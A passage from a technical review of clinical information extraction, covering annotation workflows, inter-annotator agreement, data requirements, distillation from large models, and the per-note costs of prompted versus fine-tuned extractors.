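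Most of the reference answers came from a majority vote of three models, two of which were also tested. This may have helped GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy at 76.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the fewest unjustified definite answers. Clinicians agreed with 64 of 70 sampled reference answers, but they worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves.

An extractor that processes a single note has less text to search, but it must still distinguish a concept that is absent from one the note leaves uncertain. Its output schema should include a "cannot tell" value separate from "absent", and the developer should test it on notes that leave the question open. A classifier trained only to separate present from absent needs the same value and tests.

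Asking the model for its confidence is a less dependable safeguard. In Chatrath and colleagues' tests, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 26 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### When a general model wins

A general model has the advantage when ordinary medical knowledge defines the concept and few annotated notes exist. Hier and colleagues' task met both conditions, and GPT-5.2 came close to the human annotators. Dalmia and colleagues' task met neither, and the encoders did better even though some of the actions were only implied. Whether a concept is implied therefore does not by itself determine which model is more accurate. A general model suits a question like "Does this patient have trouble walking?" but may not suit one like "Is this a medication follow-up under our rules?"

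The model also has to be strong. In MedicalBench, GPT-5 and several later models beat the encoder's curve, but GPT-4.1 and o3 did not. Medical training does not make up for a weaker model. MedGemma 27B scored 0.459 at finding follow-up sentences, the lowest of the five models Dalmia and colleagues tested. A hospital that can run only small models on its own machines probably won't match the results of the leading hosted models.

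The prompt has to name the concept and ask for indirect evidence. If the prompt is only "extract all diagnoses", the result may be closer to GPT-5's 0.33 than its 0.56.

Finally, the user has to be able to tolerate false positives. In several of these tests, general models found most of the implied concepts, but a quarter to a third or more of their positive answers were wrong by the reference standard. If nobody will check those answers against the chart, a fine-tuned model with higher precision is safer, provided there are enough examples to train one. None of these studies fine-tuned a large model on a few hundred notes to find implied concepts, so it is unclear how many examples would be enough.

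## How much annotated data is needed and who can supply it

Published projects have trained useful extractors on between 43 and about 800 annotated documents. The low figures come from a generative model with 8 billion parameters that answered a few questions about fairly uniform reports, and the high ones come from small encoders and notes with varied wording. Every project also needs annotated notes for tuning and testing, and a guideline clear enough for two people to label the same note the same way.

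### From guideline to reference standard

Annotation starts with a written guideline that settles doubtful cases in advance. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues, 2026) describes how data scientists wrote one for kidney biopsy reports at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. A consultant pathologist proposed seven items, including the number of glomeruli (the kidney's filtering units) and the final diagnosis. The data scientists spent two weeks labelling 100 reports and wrote rules for information missing from the reports. If a report mentions neither the cortex nor the medulla (the outer and inner parts of the kidney), annotators mark the cortex as present. If it records ten glomeruli and mentions no abnormality, they enter zero for the number of scarred glomeruli.

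Clinicians need to proofread the guideline. The published Great Ormond Street spreadsheet wrongly describes the cortex as the inside of the kidney and the medulla as the outside. The error probably did little harm, because annotators look for the words themselves, but a similar error in a definition of tumour size would corrupt every label.

Changing the guideline takes a lot of work once labelling has begun. The Great Ormond Street list grew to nine items, and each change forced the team to relabel every report they had finished. They did this twice, then accepted a list that was good enough and stopped labelling at 400 of their 2,111 reports.

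In a calibration round, several people label the same notes independently, compare their answers and amend the guideline. This exposes such problems while the batch is still small. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, had three physicians label a pilot batch of 216 notes from Japanese primary-care clinics. All three recorded the same vaccination details in 99.5% of notes, but the same body temperature in only 71.8%. They agreed on whether the patient had a fever barely more often than they would have by chance, because they had different rules for notes without a measured temperature. They settled on one definition and applied it to the whole collection.

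*A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* (Dong, Delange and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard annotation procedure at Rennes University Hospital in France. Two medical specialists label a shared subset, and software calculates their agreement. If agreement falls below a set threshold, they analyse the disagreements, revise the guideline, correct the existing labels and measure agreement again.

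After calibration, the strictest projects have two people label every note and a third settle their disagreements, a step called adjudication. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,394 Stanford notes this way in *SHIELD*. Their task was to find names, dates and other identifiers for software to replace, which uses the same span tagging as concept extraction. A large language model marked candidates, two of 12 trained labellers reviewed each note separately, and a senior annotator decided wherever they differed. Starting from a model's marks saves time, but if the model misses a name and both reviewers rely on its marks, they will agree and the senior annotator won't review the omission.

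Voting is another way to settle disagreements between annotators. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 epilepsy notes with three annotators each. The researchers took the majority answer and adjudicated the remaining disagreements by hand. Yoshihara and colleagues also voted, but they used three physicians only for the pilot batch and one for the rest, so 106 of their 151 test notes have a single annotator. Their models scored about the same on those notes as on the test notes with three annotators.

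### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on some notes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each mark a symptom as present in half of the notes, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, meaning their agreement is 80% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues set their kappa threshold at 0.8.

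Kappa falls sharply when findings are rare. If two annotators each mark a symptom in 5 of 100 notes, and three of those notes are the same, they agree on 96 notes. But chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.58. Kappa is more informative here because each annotator missed 40% of the notes the other marked as positive.

The same effect appears in real projects. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) compared two annotators on four sets of reports. The annotators agreed on 97.3% of fields in breast pathology reports, with a kappa of 0.87. On bone marrow reports they agreed on 92.4%, but kappa was only 0.54. Only 7% of the bone marrow reports confirmed untreated myelodysplastic syndrome, the blood cancer of interest.

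A low kappa can reflect real disagreement between annotators as well as the rarity of a concept. Yoshihara and colleagues' three physicians agreed on 93.9% of symptom labels, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more annotators, was 0.31. The team attribute this to the rarity of most of the symptoms. However, the final labels record fever in 59% of notes, and its kappa was about 0.02 because definitions of fever differed. A project should therefore check low values concept by concept before dismissing them. It can also calculate the F1 of one annotator against another, which ignores the notes that both left blank.

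### Who annotates and how long it takes

Medical students trained by senior physicians did much of the labelling for Liu and colleagues, and a haematologist labelled the bone marrow reports. On the test reports, a second annotator, always a student, agreed with the first on every field in 75.5% to 85.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute 48.7% of the disagreements to human error and 39.4% to ambiguity in the reports. Annotators often overlooked a lymph node sample in long breast reports, and they confused left and right in kidney reports. A more senior annotator could easily make the same mistakes, so adding a second annotator may help more than using a more senior one.

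Great Ormond Street used even less clinical time, because data scientists did the labelling and met clinicians only three times in three months. This arrangement suits facts that a careful reader can find with a good guideline, but it is less suited to concepts that need clinical judgement, such as the implied diagnoses in MedicalBench.

Annotation time varies from seconds to most of an hour:

- Dong and colleagues' specialists read one sentence at a time and marked a condition as present, absent or unknown. This took 1.2 to 2.9 seconds per sentence, compared with 7.8 to 16.5 seconds in projects that mark the exact span.
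- Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, report that a physician took three hours to mark the negated passages in 100 radiology reports, or just under two minutes each.
- In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, reviewers took 2.5 minutes per note to answer one question, whether the patient came from a care facility. At a research assistant's pay of $15 to $20 an hour, that is $0.63 to $0.83 per note.
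- *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* gives 15 to 20 minutes for a trained clinician to review one record for eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet.
- In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 breast cancer cases, or 46 minutes per case.

Labelling 400 notes would take one person about 17 hours at 2.5 minutes each and more than 300 hours at 46 minutes each. Having two people label every note doubles the total time. Labelling sentences is faster than marking spans. At the Rennes rates, labelling the 12,119 sentences in that project takes between 4 and 10 hours, while span marking at the slower rates would take 26 to 56 hours. However, a model trained on sentence labels cannot return the position of a mention.

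Prompting also takes skilled work. The esophagitis team spent 60 to 80 hours building their prompt pipeline, enough time for a clinician to review 180 to 320 records.

### Training, development and test sets

Developers split the annotated notes into a training set for teaching the model, a development set for choosing settings and prompts, and a test set held back for the final score. The choice of settings can determine whether training works at all. Liu and colleagues' Llama model averaged 89.3% with a learning rate of 0.0001, 5.0% with a rate ten times higher, and 80.3% with one ten times lower. The learning rate controls how much each training step adjusts the model's weights.

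All notes about one patient should go into the same part of the data split, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next. Yoshihara and colleagues divided their notes this way. Dong and colleagues removed identical sentences before the split. Weng and colleagues allowed one patient's reports on both sides of the split, on the grounds that patients return for repeat scans. This is reasonable for a tool that will stay in the same hospital, but it probably overstates performance on new patients.

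A project needs labelled documents for development and testing as well as for training. Liu and colleagues needed only 100 training reports to match the second annotator on breast pathology, but they also labelled 293 development reports and 294 test reports. A smaller development set might have been enough.

Zero-shot extraction removes only the need for a training set. A project still needs a guideline, some annotated notes for refining the prompt, and a human-verified test set to measure how often the model is wrong. Weng and colleagues refined their prompt on about 80 reports. Ojemann and colleagues' general model wrote long answers, so they also had to sort 600 of them by hand into "yes", "no" and "unclear" to train a classifier to label the rest. Constrained decoding would now make that step unnecessary.

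### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as its training set grows. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25%, 50% and 100% of the training reports in each collection, and looked for the point where it matched the second annotator. The scores below are the share of test reports with every field right:

| Reports | Training reports needed to match the second annotator | Second annotator | GPT-4, zero-shot | Llama 3.1 8B, full training set |
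|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 100 of 391 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Kidney pathology | 95 of 95 | 83.3% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| Prostate MRI | 43 of 172 | 83.1% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| Bone marrow pathology | 72 of 289 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

In three of the four collections, the smallest training set tested was already enough, so the true minimum may be lower. These training sets are very small by older standards. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier statistical system for breast pathology that needed more than 6,000 annotated reports to reach 90%.

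However, matching a second annotator is a modest target. The first annotator supplied the reference answers, and the model probably learned that annotator's habits in training, while the second annotator had only the written instructions. Each report also required only two to four answers. Without any training reports, GPT-4, a 2023 model, beat the second annotator on three collections and the fine-tuned Llama on one.

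Fine-tuning raised Llama's average from 55.8% to 90.0%, a large gain for a hospital that can run only a small model on its own machines. A hospital that could have used GPT-4, which averaged 86.1%, would have gained only about four points by using the fine-tuned Llama instead.

Ojemann and colleagues compared a fine-tuned encoder with a zero-shot model on whether a patient had been free of seizures since the last visit or for the past year, whichever period was shorter. They fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on hospital notes, on up to 700 notes in steps of 70 and tested it on 300 others. Llama 2 13B, with a zero-shot prompt, answered about three-quarters correctly. ClinicalBERT did worse with 140 notes or fewer, was not significantly better until it had 420, and reached 84% with all 700.

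The crossing point depends on the prompt as well as the notes. Ojemann and colleagues tried four zero-shot prompts, which scored between 50% and 74%. Only the best one, which supplied the date of the note in a simulated conversation, beat a program that always gave the most common answer. Against a weaker prompt, ClinicalBERT would have needed fewer notes to overtake Llama 2. They chose the prompt on the same 300 notes they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates Llama 2's score. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably raise the crossing point well above 420 notes.

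Llama 2 was less accurate than ClinicalBERT but good enough for some purposes. Ojemann and colleagues ran both models on 84,675 notes to compare seizure outcomes between groups of patients, for example by income and insurance. Llama 2 reproduced 10 of the 11 significant differences found with ClinicalBERT.

Encoders needed more notes in a Dutch study, *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,000 general-practice notes about patients with chest infections, and encoders were trained to classify nine signs and symptoms as present, absent or not reported. With 200 training notes, the better encoder's F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 depending on the symptom. With 1,600, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 and averaged 0.74. Most of the improvement had come by about 800 notes.

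The figures of 43, 420 and 800 are not directly comparable because the studies used different stopping points. Liu and colleagues stopped when the model matched a person, Ojemann and colleagues when it outperformed a competing approach, and Spiero and colleagues when more notes stopped helping. A hospital should decide which of these targets it needs before it budgets for annotation.

### What sets the number

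The rarest label usually determines how many notes a project needs. In the Dutch notes, doctors recorded confusion as present in only 1.0% of patients, so a random sample of 800 notes would contain about eight examples and 1,600 would contain about 16. Getting 100 examples would take about 10,000 notes. The encoders detected confusion poorly however many notes they were trained on. A long list of labels makes the problem worse because it usually includes several rare ones.

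Targeted sampling can supply rare cases with less annotation. Dong and colleagues first ran keyword rules over their sentences and discarded some that were unlikely to mention the condition. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite a study of bone marrow reports that used active learning, in which the model helps choose which documents people label next. The model's score levelled off after 350 annotated reports and was higher than with random selection. A test set still has to be a random sample, because a set enriched with positive cases makes precision look better than it will be in routine use.

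Hand-written rules can outperform trained models when a concept has few examples. Very few of the Rennes sentences described a family history of cancer, and for that concept the rules averaged an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the trained models.

Fewer annotated examples are needed when clinical notes describe a concept in standard wording. Physicians in Yoshihara and colleagues' study wrote rules that scored 0.926 on fatigue and muscle or joint pain, the same as the best fine-tuned model. The rules scored only 0.168 on the date when symptoms began, which clinic notes phrase in many ways, such as "yesterday morning", while the fine-tuned model scored 0.957.

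Larger models tend to learn more from the same notes. Yoshihara and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma 2 on 500 notes, and the one with 27 billion weights scored 0.906 while the one with 2 billion scored 0.822. They trained each version by a different method, so size may not explain the whole gap.

The amount of annotated data needed also depends on how well a zero-shot or few-shot model performs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, scored 0.875 on the same Japanese notes with 18 examples in the prompt. With only 151 test notes, Yoshihara and colleagues could not distinguish this score from the 0.906 of their best fine-tuned model. In Ye and Mitchell's reduced-data runs, fine-tuning overtook prompting at about 60 abstracts.

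Unlabelled notes are a weak substitute for labelled ones. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, continued the pretraining of several encoders on 3.4 million referral texts from Chilean waiting lists. The encoders improved, but the gains were small relative to the computing required. When a hospital has no labelled data, they recommend prompting a general model.

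### Labels made by a large model

A hospital can also have a large model do most of the labelling. The usual steps are:

1. People label a small set of notes, and developers refine a prompt on part of it.
2. A large model, the teacher, uses the prompt to label thousands of other notes.
3. People check a sample of these silver labels, or the ones that seem least reliable.
4. Developers train a small model, the student, on the result.
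5. They test the student on notes that people have labelled.

This is distillation, and GLiNER, the small zero-shot encoder trained on ChatGPT's labels, is an example. In SHIELD, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 13,000 Stanford notes, and Posada and colleagues trained DeBERTa v3, an encoder with 184 million weights, on those labels. On the 1,381 human-verified notes that remained after they removed duplicates, DeBERTa had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.88.

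The main attraction of distillation was its lower cost. Posada and colleagues estimated that running Gemini over the whole Stanford archive, about 158 billion tokens, would cost about $694,000, with only $23,700 of that for reading the notes and the rest for writing out the answers. With distillation, the hospital pays the vendor to process 13,000 notes and runs the student model on its own machines.

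The student was less accurate than its teacher, Gemini. Its recall averaged 0.81 over nine categories, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, and it was significantly worse in eight of the nine. Locations were the weakest category. The student found 55% of them, and none of the four large models that Posada and colleagues tested found more than 66%.

A student model is more likely to learn its teacher's consistent errors than its occasional ones. If the teacher records a father's heart attack as the patient's in one note out of 20, the student will probably learn the correct pattern from the other 19. The student learns the mistake as a rule if the teacher makes it every time. Omissions do similar damage, because each abbreviation the teacher misses becomes an example that trains the student to ignore it. Checking a random sample of silver labels can reveal a consistent error, and developers can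 then correct the prompt and relabel the notes.

Weng and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by training on model-made labels instead of human ones. They trained 1,260 small encoders to find negated passages in radiology reports, using 42 to 4,200 reports with either human or model-made labels. Human labels gave a higher F1 throughout, by about 0.042 with small training sets and 0.022 with large ones. Part of the gap may again reflect one annotator's habits, because the same physician made most of the labels for both training and testing.

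Student models were about equally accurate whichever teacher model labelled their training data, although the teachers' own scores differed slightly. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. On an easy task like this, a hospital could use an open-weight teacher and keep its notes on site.

### Deciding which labels people check

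Reviewers cannot check every silver label, so some projects use software to flag doubtful ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (Yu, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 1,100 heart MRI reports. Its system, CMR-EXTR, extracts 52 values per report, such as the volume of each heart chamber. The teacher model, GPT-OSS-20B, extracted one value at a time, and software gave each value a confidence score. People reviewed the values that scored below 0.7, fewer than 1% of the total. The student model, a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, then learned to write all 52 values in one pass.

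The confidence score is the average of three checks. One measures whether the value is plausible for a human heart, and another whether the model gives the same answer in three runs. The third tests whether related values fit together. For instance, the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, should equal the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full chamber. If a is the extracted value and b the calculated one, the score is

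s = exp(−2|a − b| / (a + b))

With a stroke volume of 80 ml and a full volume of 160 ml, the ejection fraction should be 50%. If the model returns 60%, the score for this check, s, is 0.83. Even for the worst possible mismatch, s cannot fall below about 0.14. If the other two checks both score 1, the average is still 0.71 at that minimum, and nobody reviews the value.

CMR-EXTR got 99.65% of values right, and every value right in 89.55% of reports. The test answers appear to come from the same teacher model and review process as the training labels, so these figures mainly measure how well the student model reproduces the teacher's corrected output. Yu and colleagues also checked two samples of 100 values and found errors in 42% of the low-confidence sample and 1% of the high-confidence sample, so the confidence score directs reviewers to values that are more likely to be wrong.

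Reviewing only the low-confidence values may still miss more errors than it catches. The 1,100 reports contain 57,200 values, so at those error rates reviewers would have corrected fewer than 240 mistakes and left about 570 in the high-confidence group. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on one error in a sample of 100.

Great Ormond Street runs each biopsy report through two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both small enough for a standard hospital laptop. Each model answers the nine questions about the report, and if they differ on three or more answers, the software sends the report to a clinician. On the 400 hand-labelled reports, Gemma got 84.3% of answers right and Llama 83.4%.

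However, both models gave the same wrong answer in 14.0% of cases, so about 18% of the answers they agreed on were wrong. These figures are rough because a third small model judged whether free-text answers matched, and it often treated equivalent diagnoses as different. Clinicians should therefore also check a random sample of the answers the models agree on.

A hospital should read the vendor's terms before it trains a student model on a hosted model's output. These terms commonly bar customers from using outputs to build competing models, and it may be unclear whether an in-house tagger is a competing model. An open-weight teacher model usually makes this simpler, though its licence can also carry conditions. OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

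### Notes that nobody labelled

Limited budgets can also bias which notes are labelled. Yoshihara and colleagues could afford to label only 802 of their 2,020 candidate notes. The patients in the unlabelled notes had a median age of 3, compared with 15 in the labelled ones, and came disproportionately from particular clinics. Two of the five clinics contributed almost nothing to the analysis. Small children cannot describe a headache or a sore throat, so their notes probably differ in content as well as style. The fine-tuned model's F1 of 0.906 is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on toddlers.

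If a project labels its notes in random order and the money runs out early, the finished part still resembles the rest. Posada and colleagues instead chose their notes with an algorithm that favours under-represented combinations of age, sex, race, ethnicity, note type and note length. This ensures variety, but the sample no longer has the same proportions as the archive, so a model's average score on it can differ from its average across the archive.

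A fine-tuned model can also lose accuracy on notes by people unlike those who wrote its training notes. Ojemann and colleagues fine-tuned ClinicalBERT only on notes by epilepsy specialists. On 100 notes by other neurologists, its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while zero-shot Llama 2 scored 76%. On 100 notes by doctors and other staff outside neurology, ClinicalBERT scored 52% and Llama 2 scored 49%, a difference that was not significant. An epilepsy registry that collects notes from every department would need labelled notes from each of them for testing, and probably for training.

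## What each approach costs per note

A hospital pays some costs before an extractor processes its first routine note. These fixed costs are annotation, training, validation and the work of connecting the extractor to the record system. Running costs continue as long as the extractor is in use, and cover tokens or GPU time, human review and maintenance. A fine-tuned extractor usually has higher fixed costs than a hosted general model and lower running costs, so it becomes the cheaper choice only above a certain number of notes. That break-even volume is

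N = (F_tuned − F_prompted) / (r_prompted − r_tuned)

where F is the fixed cost of each approach and r is its running cost per note. Costs that are the same for both, such as annotating a test set, cancel out. If the fine-tuned extractor costs as much per note as the general model, or more, it never breaks even.

### A worked case

Suppose a hosted model receives 2,000 tokens per note, including the instructions, and writes 400. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced general model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These prices were the same in October 2026 and at the start of December. The input and output each cost $0.004, so a note costs $0.008.

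The fine-tuned encoder needs 400 annotated training notes. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every note, annotation takes 200 hours and costs $12,000 at $60 an hour. The zero-shot model costs $0.008 per note, so if we ignore the encoder's running cost, the two approaches break even at 12,000 / 0.008 = 1.5 million notes. That is about five times the number of discharge summaries in MIMIC-Note-Extract.

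The token counts suit a clinic note better than a discharge summary. Hu and colleagues' training notes from a Texas medical group average 978 tokens, which leaves room for a page of instructions. Their intensive-care notes average 2,106 tokens and would use up the whole input allowance. Output length varies even more. Each item takes roughly 35 tokens in the JSON format shown earlier, so 400 tokens hold about 11 items. A summary with 80 items would need 2,800 output tokens and cost $0.032, and the break-even volume would fall to 375,000.

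The choice of model matters at least as much:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per note | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.032 | 375,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.008 | 1.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December 2026) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.003 | 4 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0004 | 30 million |

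The prices for the two larger GPT models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at the same price as Haiku. Few hospitals will ever process 30 million notes, so if one of the cheapest models is accurate enough for the task, saving on token fees is not a reason to annotate notes for fine-tuning.

These figures go out of date quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a 30 July 2026 price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 and $6 per million tokens to $0.20 and $1.20. In the worked case, that cut alone would have raised the break-even volume from 2.7 million notes to 13.6 million. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, which will halve its break-even volume to 2 million notes.

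### Changing the assumptions

The same $12,000 of annotation gives very different results when the hospital uses Sonnet 5.5 in other ways:

| Change to the worked case | Cost per note | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing at half price | $0.004 | 3 million |
| Processing only in the United States | $0.0088 | 1.4 million |
| 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens | $0.028 | 430,000 |
| A separate prompt for each of 29 concepts | $0.12 | 100,000 |
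| The same 29 prompts, with the note cached | $0.041 | 290,000 |

Batch discounts suit registries and research, which usually don't need immediate results. Anthropic halves its input and output token prices for batch requests. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests to its current models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if they can wait up to eight. Both companies charge 10% extra to process requests to recent models within a chosen region.

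Reasoning tokens, the text a model writes before its answer, are easy to overlook because the user may never see them. Google states that its output price includes them. If Sonnet writes 2,000 reasoning tokens for a 400-token answer, the output costs six times as much as the answer alone would. Hospitals can estimate costs more accurately from the token counts on a trial bill than from the length of the visible answers.

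Asking about one concept at a time is expensive because the model must reprocess the note for each question. The benchmark of 46 models on common conditions used 29 separate questions per note. Doing the same in the worked case raises the input to 58,000 tokens and the cost fifteenfold, even if the answers still total only 400 tokens.

Prompt caching removes much of this cost. The provider stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when later prompts start with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than normal input, and each reuse costs 5% of the normal price. If the note takes 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens and comes before the question, the first prompt stores the note, the other 28 reuse it, and the total falls from $0.12 to $0.041. Most of the remaining cost is for the 29 sets of instructions. Providers usually set a minimum length for cached text,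 so short notes may not qualify.

If each note needs only one prompt, the instructions should come first because they repeat from note to note. Caching also makes few-shot prompts cheap. Ten annotated examples that add 3,000 tokens would cost $0.006 per note at full price but $0.0003 from the cache. This works only if every note gets the same examples, so it does not help a system that searches for the examples most similar to each note.

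Yearly re-annotation can prevent a fine-tuned extractor from ever breaking even. Suppose a hospital labels 100 new notes a year to keep up with changes in how doctors write. At the same rates, that costs $3,000. If V is the number of notes per year, c the hosted fee per note and M the yearly upkeep, the time to break even is

T = F / (cV − M)

With a million notes a year, the hosted fee is $8,000 and T is 12,000 / 5,000 = 2.4 years, compared with 1.5 years without the upkeep. At 375,000 notes a year, the fee equals the upkeep, so the hospital never recovers the $12,000. A prompted system also has upkeep, because staff have to retest the prompt whenever the provider retires a model, so M should include only the difference in upkeep between the two systems.

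### Running a model on one's own machines

The worked case treated the encoder as free to run, but Hu and colleagues measured the GPU time encoders need and compared it with that of fine-tuned generative models. Their data were 1,588 annotated notes: 1,342 from UT Physicians in Texas, 146 sample reports from the MTSamples collection, and 50 each from MIMIC-III and the 2010 i2b2 collection. They used QLoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and also fine-tuned BERT-type encoders pretrained on medical text. All the i2b2 notes went into the test set, to measure how well the models perform on notes from a source not used in fine-tuning.

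These are the F1 scores under exact matching for the largest LLaMA-3 model and BERT, for finding mentions and for linking details to them:

| Test notes | Training notes from the same source | Mentions: LLaMA-3 70B | Mentions: BERT | Linking: LLaMA-3 70B | Linking: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 0.937 | 0.898 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
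| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.798 | 0.744 | 0.703 |

The large model outscored BERT by about one point on mentions and four on linking where annotated notes were plentiful. Its lead was larger where they were scarce, reaching more than seven points on mentions in the i2b2 notes. Model size mattered less, as LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights scored 0.852 on the i2b2 mentions, closer to the 70-billion version than to BERT.

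Some of the i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which is also the source of MIMIC-III. The training set therefore already contained 25 notes from one of the test hospitals, which weakens the i2b2 test as evidence of how the models would perform at a new hospital. Hu and colleagues also manually checked 40 sentences from each collection and found that the reference annotations missed entities that the models identified. They put the annotation error rate at 7.5%.

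The extra accuracy needs far more computing. Hu and colleagues ran every model on Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory:

| | BERT | LLaMA-3 8B | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 1,413 notes, GPU-hours | 96.8 | 38.6 | 273.5 |
| Training energy, kWh | 15.7 | 13.2 | 101.2 |
| Processing 175 test notes, GPU-hours | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Processing energy, kWh | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
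| Memory for processing, GB | 65.7 | 72.7 | 145.9 |

On average, BERT took 1.7 seconds to process a note, LLaMA-3 8B took 8.9 and LLaMA-3 70B took 45. At those speeds, a million notes would occupy one GPU for 20 days with BERT or 103 days with LLaMA-3 8B, and two GPUs for about 17 months with LLaMA-3 70B. Hu and colleagues summarise the LLaMA models as 5 to 28 times slower than BERT, but the ratio depends on the notes. In their timings, LLaMA-3 70B was about 20 times slower on the Texas notes and 51 times slower on the short MTSamples reports. BERT took longer to train than LLaMA-3 8B because it went through the notes 20 times and LLaMA only twice.

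If renting an A100 costs $2 an hour, training costs about $190 for BERT, $80 for LLaMA-3 8B and $550 for LLaMA-3 70B, all small beside the $12,000 cost of annotation. Processing a note costs about $0.0009 with BERT, $0.005 with LLaMA-3 8B and at least $0.025 with LLaMA-3 70B. Adding BERT's running cost to the worked case raises the break-even volume against Sonnet 5.5 from 1.5 million to 1.7 million notes. BERT never breaks even against Haiku 5.5, which costs only $0.0004 per note. Faster software would probably lower BERT's cost, since Hu and colleagues split every note into sentences and did not aim for maximum speed.

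Electricity is a minor expense by comparison. At Hu and colleagues' rates, processing a million notes would take about 170 kWh with BERT and 4,600 kWh with LLaMA-3 70B. At $0.15 per kWh, that is $26 and $690. At their factor of 0.39 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, emissions would be about 67 kg and 1.8 tonnes. After about 22,000 notes, the 70B model has used more energy for processing than for training.

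Hu and colleagues recommend BERT when a hospital has plenty of annotated notes, and when it has to process millions of notes or return results during patient care. They would consider a large model first when annotated notes are scarce, because it performs better on unfamiliar text. For a hospital with a single A100 GPU, they suggest LLaMA-3 8B as a compromise.

Elvas and Carvalho describe another project that used smaller hardware, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA on a single consumer graphics card in about 24 hours. Training used 12 to 13 gigabytes of memory and processing used about 6, whereas updating all the weights would have required more than 140.

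Elvas and Carvalho also ran five models without a GPU, on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. They used 20 short reports from the Hospital de Santa Maria in Lisbon, in which an oncology specialist had marked 149 mentions of eight types. MediAlbertina, a Portuguese clinical encoder with 1.5 billion weights that its developers had already fine-tuned for extraction, processed all 20 reports in 79 seconds. Four Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights, each with two examples in the prompt, took between 1,791 and 7,476 seconds. The slowest needed more than six minutes per report, so the laptop could process only about 230 reports a day with that model.

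The encoder was also more accurate, although its relaxed F1 was only 0.430. It returned 302 mentions, about twice as many as the specialist had marked, and found 65% of the true ones. The Llama models scored between 0.096 and 0.123 and found less than 9% of the true mentions. With 20 reports, the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The script tried up to three times when a Llama model returned no valid mentions, which may account for some of their extra time.

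Elvas and Carvalho estimated electricity use by multiplying the runtime by an assumed processor draw of 30 watts, which gives 0.0007 kWh for the encoder and 0.015 to 0.062 kWh for the Llama models. The energy figures therefore add no information beyond the runtimes. Even the largest amount of electricity would cost about a cent, so the practical drawback of running a generative model on a laptop is the time it takes.

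### Combining rules with a model

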